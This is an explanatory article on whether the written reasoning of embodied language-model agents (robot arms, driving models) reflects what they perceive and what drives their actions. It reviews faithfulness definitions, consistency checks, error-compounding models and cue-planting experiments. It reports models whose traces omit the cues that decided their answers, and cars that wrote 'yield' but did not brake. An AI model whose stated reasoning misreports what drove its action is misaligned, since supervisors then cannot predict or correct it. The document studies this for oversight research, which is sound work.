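# Whether the written reasoning of embodied language-model agents tracks what they perceive, and how perception errors spread through their plans

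## How embodied agents turn camera images into text and action

An embodied agent is a system that acts in a physical or simulated world based on sensor data. Examples include robot arms, self-driving cars and household robots in simulators. Many newer agents run on language models and, before they move, write a short text describing what is in front of them, what they are about to do and why. People who build and supervise these agents would like to read that text as an account of the agent's behaviour. This is justified only if the text describes what the agent perceived and the motion that follows depends on the text.

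### One step of a robot arm

In one task from LIBERO, a common set of simulated manipulation tasks, an arm at a table receives the instruction "turn on the stove". A model from *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) controls the arm, and *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the text the model wrote at its first step. The model first wrote that this was the initial frame. It placed the stove at the right-middle of the picture, the knob on the stove, and the arm at the top-center, close enough to begin. It then wrote that the immediate goal was to rotate the knob, and ended with the command "Turn the knob on the stove." After writing the text, the model outputs ten small motions at once, each a list of seven numbers for position, rotation and gripper. The arm carries out all ten, the camera takes a new image, and the model writes a new text.

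The image is the agent's *observation*, the input it receives at one step. In a car, the observation is usually several camera frames plus the car's own recent motion. The text is the *trace*, which can contain a scene description, a justification and a plan. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a reasoning chain or (in driving) a chain of causation. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) extends a VLM to also output robot motions or a driving trajectory. A *reasoning VLA*, like the one at the stove, writes a trace first.

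The odd opening about the initial frame comes from the prompt used to generate the training text. Recordings of robot demonstrations contain images and motions but no reasoning, so Yin and colleagues had to generate it. They picked out the frames where the gripper opened or closed, had a large commercial VLM write a text for each, and trained a smaller model to fill in the frames between, which gave them 273,465 annotated frames from LIBERO. They instructed the large model to declare the first frame as initial, tag every relevant object with its location, and stay within fifty words. They also forbade any statement that the previous step had succeeded or failed. If the arm drops a bowl and the next trace does not mention it, the omission may therefore reflect this rule, and a reader should not conclude that the model missed the drop.

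### What the action can read

Agents differ in which inputs the component that produces the action receives. If information can get from the observation to the action without passing through the trace, the agent has a *bypass*, and it may be impossible to tell from the action that the trace is wrong or irrelevant.

In the most restrictive design, the planner receives no images. *SCOPE* (Hindsbo, Ehsani and Mishra, 2026) uses a small language model as the planner for a camera that can pan, tilt and zoom. The planner calls a separate VLM as a tool and gets text back, such as a count or the wording of a sign. For example, when asked to go to a highway view and pan right in 15-degree steps until at least six traffic cones are visible, the planner moves the camera, requests a count and uses the result to decide whether to pan again. Hindsbo and colleagues chose this split partly for speed, since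 feeding images to the planner would add hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens (the units in which a language model processes text) per frame.

Here the planner gets visual information only through the VLM's text answers. If the VLM miscounts the cones, the planner can query it again but has nothing else to check the number against. The object-tracking tool is an exception, because it repeatedly locates its target and moves the camera on its own, so the image steers the motion without the planner's text. Any justification the planner writes is also separate from the VLM's answer, and the planner could act on the answer "seven cones" without using that justification.

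More commonly, one VLM interprets the images, writes the reasoning and chooses the actions. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs using an agent of this kind. At each planning step, the model describes the current image, reflects on its past actions and the resulting feedback, reasons about the goal, writes a plan in ordinary language, and converts that plan into actions from a fixed list. In the household environment, the list has between 171 and 298 entries, such as "find an apple", and the simulator carries out the movement.

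This agent can choose an action without relying on its own description, because the image is still in the model's context (everything it can read at that moment). It could describe a mug as being on the table but choose an action that fits the mug's actual place in the sink. It can also use the simulator's written feedback on whether an action was valid. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of the household tasks with images and 58.0% without them. On tasks like those, a bad scene description may do little harm because the images contribute little. The same would not hold for steering an arm or navigating a room, where Yang and colleagues found that removing the images cut performance by 40% to 70%.

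Reasoning VLAs go a step further and produce the motion themselves. Yin and colleagues write the design as a product of two probabilities:

P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

V is the image, L the instruction, R the trace and A the action. The model first writes a trace from the image and instruction, then produces an action from the image, the instruction and the trace. Because V appears again in the last factor, P(A | V, L, R), the action can depend on the image directly and bypass the trace. The equation holds even for a model whose actions ignore the trace entirely, so that P(A | V, L, R) equals P(A | V, L). Trinh and colleagues stress that the trace in models with this structure is an input to the action and not a log written afterwards. That is true of the architecture, but only experiments can show how much weight the trained network gives to the trace.

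Embodied agents connect camera images, text and action in several ways. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) sort driving models by these connections in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

AutoVLA, a driving model, has motion tokens in its vocabulary alongside words. It generates a reasoning trace and then a trajectory in one sequence, with each new token able to draw on the images, the instruction and the trace so far. The trajectory can therefore bypass the trace and depend directly on the images. Generating motions one token at a time is also slow and can reduce success. When Yin and colleagues added traces to an existing robot model of this kind, its success on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3% and each decision took four times as long. Their own model still generates the trace token by token, but it fills in all 70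 action values (ten motions of seven numbers each) at once. Each value can draw on the image, the instruction, the trace and the other values, so the actions can still bypass the trace. This model reached 96.8% on LIBERO.

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) adds a second, smaller network, called a diffusion decoder, to the VLM that writes the reasoning trace. The decoder starts from random noise and refines it over ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which cover roughly six seconds of driving. It uses the internal states that the VLM stored while processing the camera images, the car's recent motion and the trace, so image information is directly available to it. Even the states stored for the trace's words carry some image information, because the VLM computed them with access to the images.

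**Planners that read an embedding.** In *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the language model answers a series of questions about the scene and then produces a special planning token. The trajectory planner receives only this token's embedding (a list of numbers inside the network), not text or images. The token draws on features of the current scene, features of past scenes, the user's instruction and the answers the model has just written. Scene information can therefore enter the embedding directly, and someone reading the written answers cannot tell how much of it did.

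According to Manalu and colleagues, OmniDrive's planning head does not take the reasoning output as an input. The model produces the text and the trajectory separately from the same scene, so editing the text would not change the trajectory, even if the two nearly always agree.

In some recent models, the reasoning trace is not purely text. *CoT-VLA* (2025) replaces the text with a predicted image of the scene a few moments ahead, which a person can look at but cannot correct by typing. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) lets the model request more visual evidence in the middle of its reasoning, so later sentences may be based on different evidence than earlier ones.

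### Why developers want a trace

The idea of training a robot model to write before it moves goes back to *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Language models solve harder problems when they work step by step in text, and Zawalski and colleagues wanted the same benefit for robots. They thought a verbal plan would not be enough, because a robot also has to tie its plan to what the camera shows. Their model therefore writes its reasoning in a fixed order. It rephrases the task, lists a plan, picks the current sub-task and names a simple movement such as "move left". Then it gives the pixel position of its gripper and the name and bounding box of every object in view.

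The first purpose of the traces was to improve performance. On a real arm, with 314 trials per method, the model succeeded 66% of the time from a familiar camera angle and 64% from an unfamiliar one. The same base model without traces succeeded 44% and 30% of the time. A variant that wrote only about sub-tasks scored 48% from both angles, so the grounded details (boxes, gripper position, movement) added another 16 to 18 points. A trace is *functional* if producing it improves the model's performance, but a functional trace need not guide the robot's actions. Learning to write down where objects are may simply improve the network's perception, and the arm would then perform better even if its motions did not depend on the words.

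The second purpose was readability. In one failed attempt to pick up a screwdriver, the trace had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver, and the arm reached for the hammer. The third was correction. A person can interrupt the robot, say in plain language what is wrong, and have the trace rewritten before the robot continues. Zawalski and colleagues tested this successfully. Later developers give similar reasons. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on a Google DeepMind robot model, reports better progress on long jobs such as sorting clothes when the model first breaks them into small written movements, and adds that people can use the text to predict what the robot will do next. NVIDIA also hopes to use traces for safety checks while the car is driving and as a training signal.

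Zawalski and colleagues warned that the model could write one plan and then deviate from it when choosing an action, though they found that its reasoning traces often correlated strongly with what the arm did. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training text was written to match actions that had already happened. They computed movement labels such as "move left" from the arm's recorded movement over the next four time steps, then had a language model compose a plan and explanations that fitted the recording. A model that imitates such data will tend to produce matching text and actions whether or not the text influences the motion.

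### How long a trace stays in force

Writing out reasoning slows the robot down, since in these experiments the model produced 350 tokens per step with traces and 7 without. Zawalski and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the delay. The first was to write the high-level parts of the trace only every five steps and hold them fixed in between. The second was to run two copies of the model, one updating the plan continually while the other acted on the latest version. Holding the plan for five steps made the robot 24% faster with 72% success, against 63% for writing everything at every step. Running two copies made it 40% faster with 65% success, but needed twice the computing power. With 25 trials in all, these success rates are too close to rank, but they suggest that using a plan a few steps old did no great harm on a table where nothing else was moving.

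Other developers let the model skip written reasoning, so a step without an explanation is normal for these agents. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) trains its robot model so that it can leave out reasoning at some steps. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) has a driving model first list named driving actions. If the list looks unsafe or wrong, the model writes out its reasoning and a corrected list. It then produces the trajectory.

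An agent can execute a fixed plan or replan after each observation, and most real systems do something in between. The household agent of Yang and colleagues decides how many actions to plan ahead, and it replans from the latest state if the plan fails or an action is invalid. If somebody moves the mug while the robot is on its way to the fridge, nothing prompts the agent to look again until the plan runs out, as long as every action in the plan remains valid. The camera agent of Hindsbo and colleagues returns to its planner after every round of tool calls. The arm at the stove cannot react during its ten motions, but then it gets a new image and writes a new trace.

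An agent's memory matters as much as how often it looks. The arm at the stove starts each new trace from only the current image and the instruction. A mistake in one trace therefore cannot reach the next as text, though its physical effects, such as a knocked-over object, may remain. The arm also has no written record of anything it can no longer see. The camera agent instead appends every tool call and result to its context, so a wrong count remains available to every later decision until the task ends. The household agent keeps its past actions and their feedback but mostly only the latest image, because Yang and colleagues found that current models handled several past images poorly. ORION stores features from up to 16 earlier frames in a form that people cannot read.

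An agent's *belief* is its current estimate of the state of the world, whether written out or implicit. Researchers call it *belief inertia* when an agent keeps a belief after an observation contradicts it. An old belief can remain in many places in a long text history.

### Three links from scene to motion

Researchers separately test three links between the camera and the motor. In the stove example, the link from scene to text holds if the stove is at the right-middle of the image and the model's statement is based on that image, a property known as *grounding*. The link from text to text holds if the goal of rotating the knob follows from the description and the instruction. Either of these two links can fail while the other holds. For example, the model may misplace the stove but reason correctly from that position.

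The link from text to action is the hardest to observe from outside. If the trace includes the step "turn the knob" and the arm turns it, that is *trace-action agreement*, but the image and instruction alone might have produced the same movement. *Dependence* is a stronger condition, which holds when changing the meaning of the trace, with everything else held fixed, changes the action. A trace is *faithful*, roughly, if it reflects the process that produced the action, whether or not it describes the scene correctly.

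Dependence also determines how far a perception error spreads. If the blind planner with the camera reads "seven cones" where there are four, it stops panning too early. If a reasoning VLA writes that the stove is on the left when it is on the right, the arm may reach left, or it may go to the stove anyway because the action decoder also receives the image. In the second case the error is harmless, but the sentence about the stove would not have helped an observer predict where the arm was going.

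## What faithfulness means, and how a perception error spreads in theory

An agent's written reasoning can misdescribe the scene or how the agent came to act, and either failure can occur without the other. Suppose a robot arm has learned to pick up mugs by the handle and bowls by the rim, and now has to pick up a mug. It writes down what the object is, then closes its gripper.

| | Faithful: the word guides the grip | Unfaithful: the word does not guide the grip |
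|---|---|---|
| **True description** | The arm writes "mug" and takes the handle. With "bowl" in the text it would have gone for the rim. | The arm writes "mug" and takes the handle. It would have done so whatever the text said. |
| **False description** | The arm writes "bowl" and grips the mug by the rim, as it would a bowl. | The arm writes "bowl" and correctly takes the mug by the handle. |

An arm that writes "bowl" and takes the handle has clearly not acted on its text, but the other cases are harder to classify from behavior alone. An arm that writes "mug" and takes the handle looks the same whether or not the word mattered. An arm that writes "bowl" and grips the rim is also ambiguous, because the network may have misperceived the mug as a bowl, and that mistake could have produced both the word and the grip without the word influencing the grip. The columns differ in what the arm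 would have done if its text had contained a different word, which a single run cannot show.

A supervisor can use a false trace if it is faithful. If the trace wrongly says "bowl", the supervisor can predict that the agent will grip the object by the rim, and can prevent this by correcting the word. A true but unfaithful trace describes the scene accurately, but editing it would not change the grip.

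Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, the kind that improves performance. A robot arm's traces are functional but unfaithful if they only sharpened its perception during training. Another arm may follow every word of a badly grounded trace when it would succeed more often without writing one, so its traces are faithful but harmful. Foutter and colleagues point out that most training methods reward reasoning only through the success of the action that follows, which favours function over faithfulness.

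Some researchers use "faithfulness" more loosely. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's motions, which is close to trace-action agreement. By that definition, an arm that followed its plan but dropped the mug shows a gap. There is no gap if the plan matched the motion only by chance. The definition suits a system that picks motions to fit a plan, but a match between plan and outcome doesn't explain why the arm moved.

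### Faithfulness as the effect of overwriting a step

Foutter and colleagues give a stricter definition, for a driving model whose trace has three parts. The model describes the scene, justifies the coming move, and names a manoeuvre with two labels, one for speed (such as yielding) and one for steering (such as lane keeping). It then outputs a trajectory. Write o for the observation, z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the parts of the trace, and a for the trajectory. The policy π, the rule that assigns probabilities to everything the model outputs, factorises as:

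π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) × π(z₂ | z₁, o) × π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) × π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

This is the product that Yin and colleagues use for their robot arm, with the trace split into stages. The observation appears in every factor, so every stage has a bypass. Foutter and colleagues propose that a faithful policy would instead form a chain:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

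Here each stage depends only on the one before it, so the camera affects the steering only through the written text. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. The description mentions the tree, the clear lane beside it and the dashed line between the lanes. The justification depends only on that description, the manoeuvre "lane change left" only on the justification, and the trajectory only on the manoeuvre.

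They then define faithfulness by what happens when somebody overwrites a step. If z₂′ is a new justification, the policy is *mechanistically faithful* at that step when:

p(a | do(z₂ = z₂′), o, z₁) = the average of p(a | z₃) over manoeuvres z₃ drawn from p(z₃ | z₂′)

If the justification is replaced and the model writes a new manoeuvre from it, the trajectory should follow from that new manoeuvre, with no remaining influence from the original scene. The same must hold whichever step is overwritten. For example, changing the manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right" must produce a right turn.

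The "do" matters because models mostly write "turn right" where the road or the route turns right, so a right turn usually follows those words even if they have no effect. Overwriting the text breaks this link, because the experimenter can insert "turn right" in a scene where the model would have gone straight. Changing the scene does not separate the effect of the text from the effect of the image in the same way. If somebody removes the fallen tree and the car now stays in its lane, the steering may have changed because of the new text or directly because of the new image.

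### Why consistency does not prove faithfulness

Overwriting steps takes controlled experiments and is impractical as a training signal. Foutter and colleagues therefore looked for a test that works on ordinary traces. They check five pairs for consistency:

- the observation and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the trajectory
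- the justification and the trajectory

The last pair skips a stage to detect cases where the trajectory fits the manoeuvre label but not the stated reason. Each pair scores 1 or 0, and the trace's score is the product of these, so one inconsistent pair makes it zero.

Their proposition is that a mechanistically faithful policy, judged by a perfect judge, scores 1 on every trace. The proof starts with neighbouring stages, which should be consistent because the model generates each stage from the one before it. The remaining pair, justification and trajectory, skips a stage. The justification can affect the trajectory only through the manoeuvre, so any influence it has passes through two consistent links. All five scores are therefore 1, and so is their product.

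If the proposition holds, a single inconsistency refutes faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues digitally inserted a cyclist into a road scene. One driving model wrote that it should slow down but sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. In both cases, the written reasoning reflected the hazard, but the model did not brake appropriately.

However, the proof sketch also assumes that every link in a faithful chain works properly, which builds truth and competence into a test of faithfulness. The arm that writes "bowl" and grips the rim because of that word acts entirely through its text, yet it fails the first check because the description does not match the image. A car that reliably turned left whenever it wrote "right" would fail too, even though its action depended completely on its text. Without the assumption, a failed check means that the model either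 bypassed a link or got it wrong, and these faults need different repairs. The car that wrote "yield" and did not brake may have steered from the image alone, or may have used the word and turned it into the wrong motion.

Passing all five checks does not show that a model's reasoning is faithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could compute its trajectory from the camera images and separately write an accurate description, a sensible justification and the manoeuvre it is about to perform. It would pass every check, yet overwriting the written manoeuvre would not change the trajectory. OmniDrive, which Manalu and colleagues describe as producing text and trajectory separately, could in principle pass in this way. A better judge would not help, because there is no inconsistency to find. Foutter and colleagues still train a critic to apply the checks and reward a model for passing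 them, after a human evaluation found that good reasoning and good trajectories were only loosely coupled.

### Is a bypass always a fault?

Taken literally, the chain is too strict for a robot. The annotation scheme of Foutter and colleagues has eight labels for speed and twelve for steering, which allows at most 96 stated manoeuvres. The trajectory consists of 24 waypoints, each with two coordinates and a heading. If the trajectory depended only on the labels, a car told to stop and keep its lane would need the same distribution of trajectories whether the stop line was ten or forty metres away. Writing the distance into the description would not help, because the chain lets the description affect the trajectory only through the labels. Richer labels would reduce the problem, but it seems unlikely that any practical text could include everything that steering needs. The driving model that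 Foutter and colleagues train does not meet this standard by design, because its trajectory can depend directly on the observation.

A more reasonable requirement is that the reasoning trace determines which manoeuvre the car performs, while the image determines its exact path. Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" should then make the car turn right, along a path fitted to the junction in the camera image. Information about distances and curvature may bypass the trace, but the information that decides between turning and going straight must pass through it.

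Even this needs an exception. If someone changes the written manoeuvre to "turn right" when there is a wall on the right, a car that obeys is faithful but dangerous. Most people would want the car to act on the image instead of the text then. But doing so still bypasses the written reasoning, and if a car often does this without recording it, its traces mislead exactly when something unusual is happening. Writing a new trace that reports the wall and the changed plan would keep the safety benefit and leave the reasoning readable.

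All this favours treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reached the same conclusion for language systems, arguing that a yes-or-no definition may set a bar that no system realistically meets. For embodied agents, the degree can also differ between parts of one trace. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), experiments by Trinh and colleagues showed that the arm's actions were sensitive to the objects named in the trace but not to the order of steps or to spatial terms. A supervisor could rely on such a trace to predict what the arm will reach for, but much less to predict where or in what order it will act.

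### Errors within one step

A perception error can spread through the rest of the same reasoning trace, through text that stays in the agent's context, and through wrong actions that change the world.

Within one step, a perception error passes from the description through the reasoning to the action. For example, a driving model might describe a red light as green, cite the green light as its reason to proceed, choose to maintain speed, and drive into the junction. Each stage after the description follows reasonably from the one before, so a reader who sees only the text finds nothing wrong. Of the five consistency checks, only comparing the description with the image can catch the mistake where it starts.

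A longer chain has more places where an error can occur. If each of four links works 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, the step is correct about 96% of the time. A bypass changes this figure because the car may then brake for the red light even when its written reasoning is wrong.

### Errors that stay in the text

In the simplest model of a multi-step task, each step succeeds with probability p, so a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. Ten steps at 95% give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model and states its two assumptions, that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. The paper also derives the task length at which success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(p). Small gains in accuracy make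 this length much greater, from about 14 steps at 95% accuracy to 69 at 99%.

Both assumptions are doubtful for an agent that reads its own earlier text. Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a task that needs almost no reasoning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words, then receives one word per turn and has to keep a running total. They edited the model's previous answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were affected too. They call this effect *self-conditioning*.

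Models trained to reason at length before answering largely escaped the effect, even with a history full of wrong answers. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped ordinary models. An embodied agent cannot always do this, since it may need to remember a mug in a room it has left. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and estimated that 48% resembled self-conditioning, though they caution that judging whether a step there was correct is subjective.

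The second assumption, that nothing is ever corrected, is too pessimistic. A robot that wrongly believes the mug is in the sink can look in the sink. How much an early error matters then depends on how quickly the agent corrects it, and a small calculation shows how much. The numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose the agent has one belief, such as where the mug is, and the belief is either true or false. A true belief becomes false with probability e at each step, and a false one becomes true with probability r. If f is the chance that the belief is false now, the chance at the next step is:

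f × (1 − r) + (1 − f) × e

In the long run, the probability that the belief is false settles at f = e/(e + r). An agent with e = 0.02 and r = 0.5 has a false belief about 4% of the time, while one with the same e but r = 0.05 has a false belief about 29% of the time. Both make new mistakes at the same rate while their beliefs are true, but a false belief lasts two steps on average in the first agent and twenty in the second.

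The calculation assumes that the task is long and that e and r stay constant, however long the belief has been false. Starting from a true belief, the slow corrector's chance of holding a false one reaches only about 15% after ten steps. Self-conditioning would break the assumption of a constant e, since old errors would make new ones more likely. The long-run share of steps with a false belief depends only on the ratio of e to r, so making perception errors ten times rarer reduces it as much as making corrections ten times likelier at each step. But an agent with rare, long-lasting errors may be harder to supervise, because each error can do damage for twenty steps.

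An agent without written memory can still repeat a perception error. The robot arm at the stove writes each trace afresh from the current image. If each trace were an independent attempt, r would be 1 − e and the belief would be false only a fraction e of the time. But camera images are rarely independent. If the lighting makes the mug look like a bowl, it will probably look like a bowl in the next frame too, so the model can make the same mistake twenty times in a row.

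Correction can fail even when the observation is clear. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) say an agent should compute its belief at each step from its previous belief and the new observation. Most language-model agents never do this explicitly, but append each action and observation to a growing history and leave the model to work out the current state. In one example, an agent receives an observation that lists a knife on a table, then writes that it still needs to find a knife. The observations are text, so visual error cannot explain this. Wang and colleagues found that false beliefs often survive a contradicting observation, and that agents succeed more often when given the true state.

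In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), most of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on tasks where objects moved involved a conflict with earlier evidence, often because the agent relied on an outdated location. The paper attributes the difficulty to replacing old information rather than storing more of it. In terms of the calculation, a longer memory does not by itself improve r.

### Errors that change the world

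*EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated 3D environment that had to deliver a report to a person outside a kiosk. The agent turned its view and concluded that it had left the kiosk, although its position had not changed. It then gave the report to the clerk inside. Its false belief had led to an action that correcting its written reasoning could not undo. The agent recognised that it had reached the wrong recipient but still did not complete the delivery.

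Ji and colleagues had another model, GPT-6-Astra, review all 100 failed runs of Gemini-4-Argon, the strongest model they tested. It attributed 63 of the failures to earlier unresolved errors that left later stages without the information or conditions they needed. These errors were of every kind, not only perception errors, and the exact count is uncertain because it rests on one model's judgement. Ji and colleagues also examined 35 tasks in which six selected models all began with a failed attempt to talk to a character and received an explicit failure message. The two best models later got a required reply in 17 of the 35, so such a message is evidently not enough for reliable recovery.

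The classical theory of this route comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns from recordings of an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual training assumes test situations resemble those in training, but the imitator's own actions determine which situations it meets. For example, a robot arm that mistakes a mug for a bowl may knock it over. The next image then shows a mug lying on its side, which perhaps no demonstration contained. Even if the system describes that image correctly, it may not have learned how to respond.

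*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result that an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can lose up to T²ε more than the expert over T steps, if the loss per step is at most one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an imitator that never recovers loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. With ε = 0.01, the expected loss is about 0.5 steps in a ten-step task and 2.0 in a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the imitator recovered at once, the expected loss would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2 steps.

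Quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only linearly, as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This u is small if the worst mistake is pushing a mug a few centimetres aside, and large if the mug can break. Their training method, DAgger, lets the imitator act, has the expert say what the imitator should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data.

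Later theory found that errors can grow more slowly or much faster, depending on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that an imitator trained only on recordings can keep error growth linear if the expert is deterministic, the imitator uses one rule at every step and could in principle represent the expert exactly, and training uses a suitable loss. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that for continuous motions such as a robot's, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that naturally dampens disturbances. Policies that output several motions at once or use diffusion, as many reasoning VLAs do, can avoid this exponential growth.

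None of these theorems includes a reasoning trace. They treat the agent as a single rule that maps inputs to actions, so whether writing helps it recover from errors has to be tested experimentally. Those experiments have to let the agent act, because a test that only compares a predicted trajectory with a recorded one, without moving the car, cannot show how errors build up as the car's actions change its later inputs. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own evaluation.

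### Dependence carries corrections too

Suppose that at each step an agent's action follows the trace with probability d, whether or not the trace is right, and otherwise follows the image directly. If the trace leads to a wrong action 10% of the time and the direct route does so 4% of the time, the overall rate of wrong actions is d × 10% + (1 − d) × 4%. This rate is 9.4% at d = 0.9 and 4.6% at d = 0.1, so in this example the agent that mostly bypasses its trace performs better.

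If a supervisor corrects every false trace before the agent acts, the rate falls to 0.4% at d = 0.9, but only to 3.6% at d = 0.1. This is because d multiplies both the harm from a false trace and the benefit from correcting it. A developer who makes actions depend more on the text therefore needs accurate descriptions, or someone who can correct them in time.

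## Tests on still images of whether reasoning reports what the model used

The VLM inside an embodied agent can also answer questions about single images, which lets researchers study how the model's text relates to a scene without motion. The model receives an image and a question, usually multiple-choice, then writes out its reasoning and picks an answer. The reasoning may misdescribe the image, or it may describe the image correctly but omit whatever decided the answer, and these two faults need different tests.

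### How often the descriptions are false

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, checked traces one step at a time. A judge model first describes the image in detail, then splits the trace into steps and labels each one as perception (a claim about what the picture contains) or reasoning (an inference from earlier claims). It checks only the perception steps against the image. The share it marks as false is called the "unfaithful perception rate", but this measures grounding rather than faithfulness, since a false step may still have guided the answer.

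Two of the researchers labelled 300 traces by hand to test the judge. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 for its count of perception steps and 0.69 for its count of false ones, so the rates below are rough.

ThinkLite-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, made false claims in 8.4% of its perception steps on MMVP, a set of 300 perception questions. The rate was 13.4% on MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench, which targets visual illusions and hallucinations. Three similar models had error rates between 6.9% and 11.8% on MMVP. The hand-labelled traces averaged a little over three perception steps. If errors were independent, about 23% of traces with three perception steps would contain at least one false claim at a rate of 8.4% per step.

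Accurate descriptions were only loosely associated with correct answers. On MMVP, OpenVLThinker had the highest rate of false steps (11.8%) and the highest accuracy (50.7%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest of both (6.9% and 30.7%). Four models are too few to show a trend, but the mismatch also appeared within individual traces. In some, the model reached the right answer after describing things that were not in the picture, and in others it described the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

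Uppaal and colleagues also tried repairing the traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged the first false step, the model being tested rewrote it in up to three attempts, and generation continued from the corrected text. On HallusionBench, this cut ThinkLite-VL's false steps from 22.0% to 7.9% and raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 64.3%, which suggests that some of the false descriptions had been affecting answers. But OpenVLThinker's accuracy on MMVP fell by three points even though its descriptions improved. The method itself also accounts for part of the drop in false steps, because one Claude model filtered the steps and another scored them. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps on MMVP, its rate of false steps fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, compared with 1.7% when Claude checked them.

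### Planting a cue and looking for it in the trace

Even a completely accurate description of an image may not have influenced the model's answer. The cue test therefore gives the answer a known cause. Researchers plant a cue in the image or the prompt, confirm that it shifts the model's answers, and then check whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran this test on 12 VLMs. They used 100 questions about depth, such as whether a pillow in a red box or a desk in a blue box is closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to the wrong one. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures the cue's effect, and they kept only the cues with a statistically significant effect. For the questions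 where the model's answer had followed the cue, they had GPT-4.1 sort the traces by whether they relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or left it out.

The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written into the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers mentioned cues far more often than the other models, whose rate was close to zero no matter how strongly a cue affected their answers. The models trained with reinforcement learning still mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned box thickness or left-right position.

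The results were more complicated for cues that occur naturally in photographs. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the background often indicates whether a bird is a land or water species, and the models cited the background in 41% to 94% of cases. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair is more common among women, but 11 of the 12 models never cited gender when explaining their answer about hair colour, and the twelfth did so 1% of the time. The models may have cited gender less partly because it had less effect, changing accuracy by at most ten points. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy shifted by seven points with the background and five with gender, yet it cited the background 70% of the time and never cited gender.

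Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it would look reasonable, though they say they have no theory to explain the difference. If they are right, traces are least informative about the influences a supervisor would most want to catch. Some traces did contain a warning sign, in which the model argued correctly for one answer and then abruptly gave the other. In one case, it described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, but less common with image cues.

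### Mentioning a cue does not mean resisting it

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether more mentions of a cue indicate a safer model, using four open models with four to nine billion parameters. In one task, the model had to name the colour of a polygon. The cue was a set of marks on the image, a written hint, or both, and it always pointed to the same wrong option. The researchers compared conditions only on scenes where the model had answered correctly without cues.

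This left 50 scenes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With misleading marks alone, the model chose the wrong answer the marks pointed to in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its trace mentioned no cue. When the researchers added the written hint, wrong answers rose to 49, but only 6 of them came with a trace that mentioned no cue. Counting only failures with no cue mentioned would therefore show a large improvement, even though the model was wrong more often.

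Those 49 traces also mentioned the written hint more often than the marks in the image, although the marks alone had been enough to mislead the model in most scenes. Thirty-five named only the hint, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. The test cannot show whether the model failed to detect the marks or left them out of its written reasoning.

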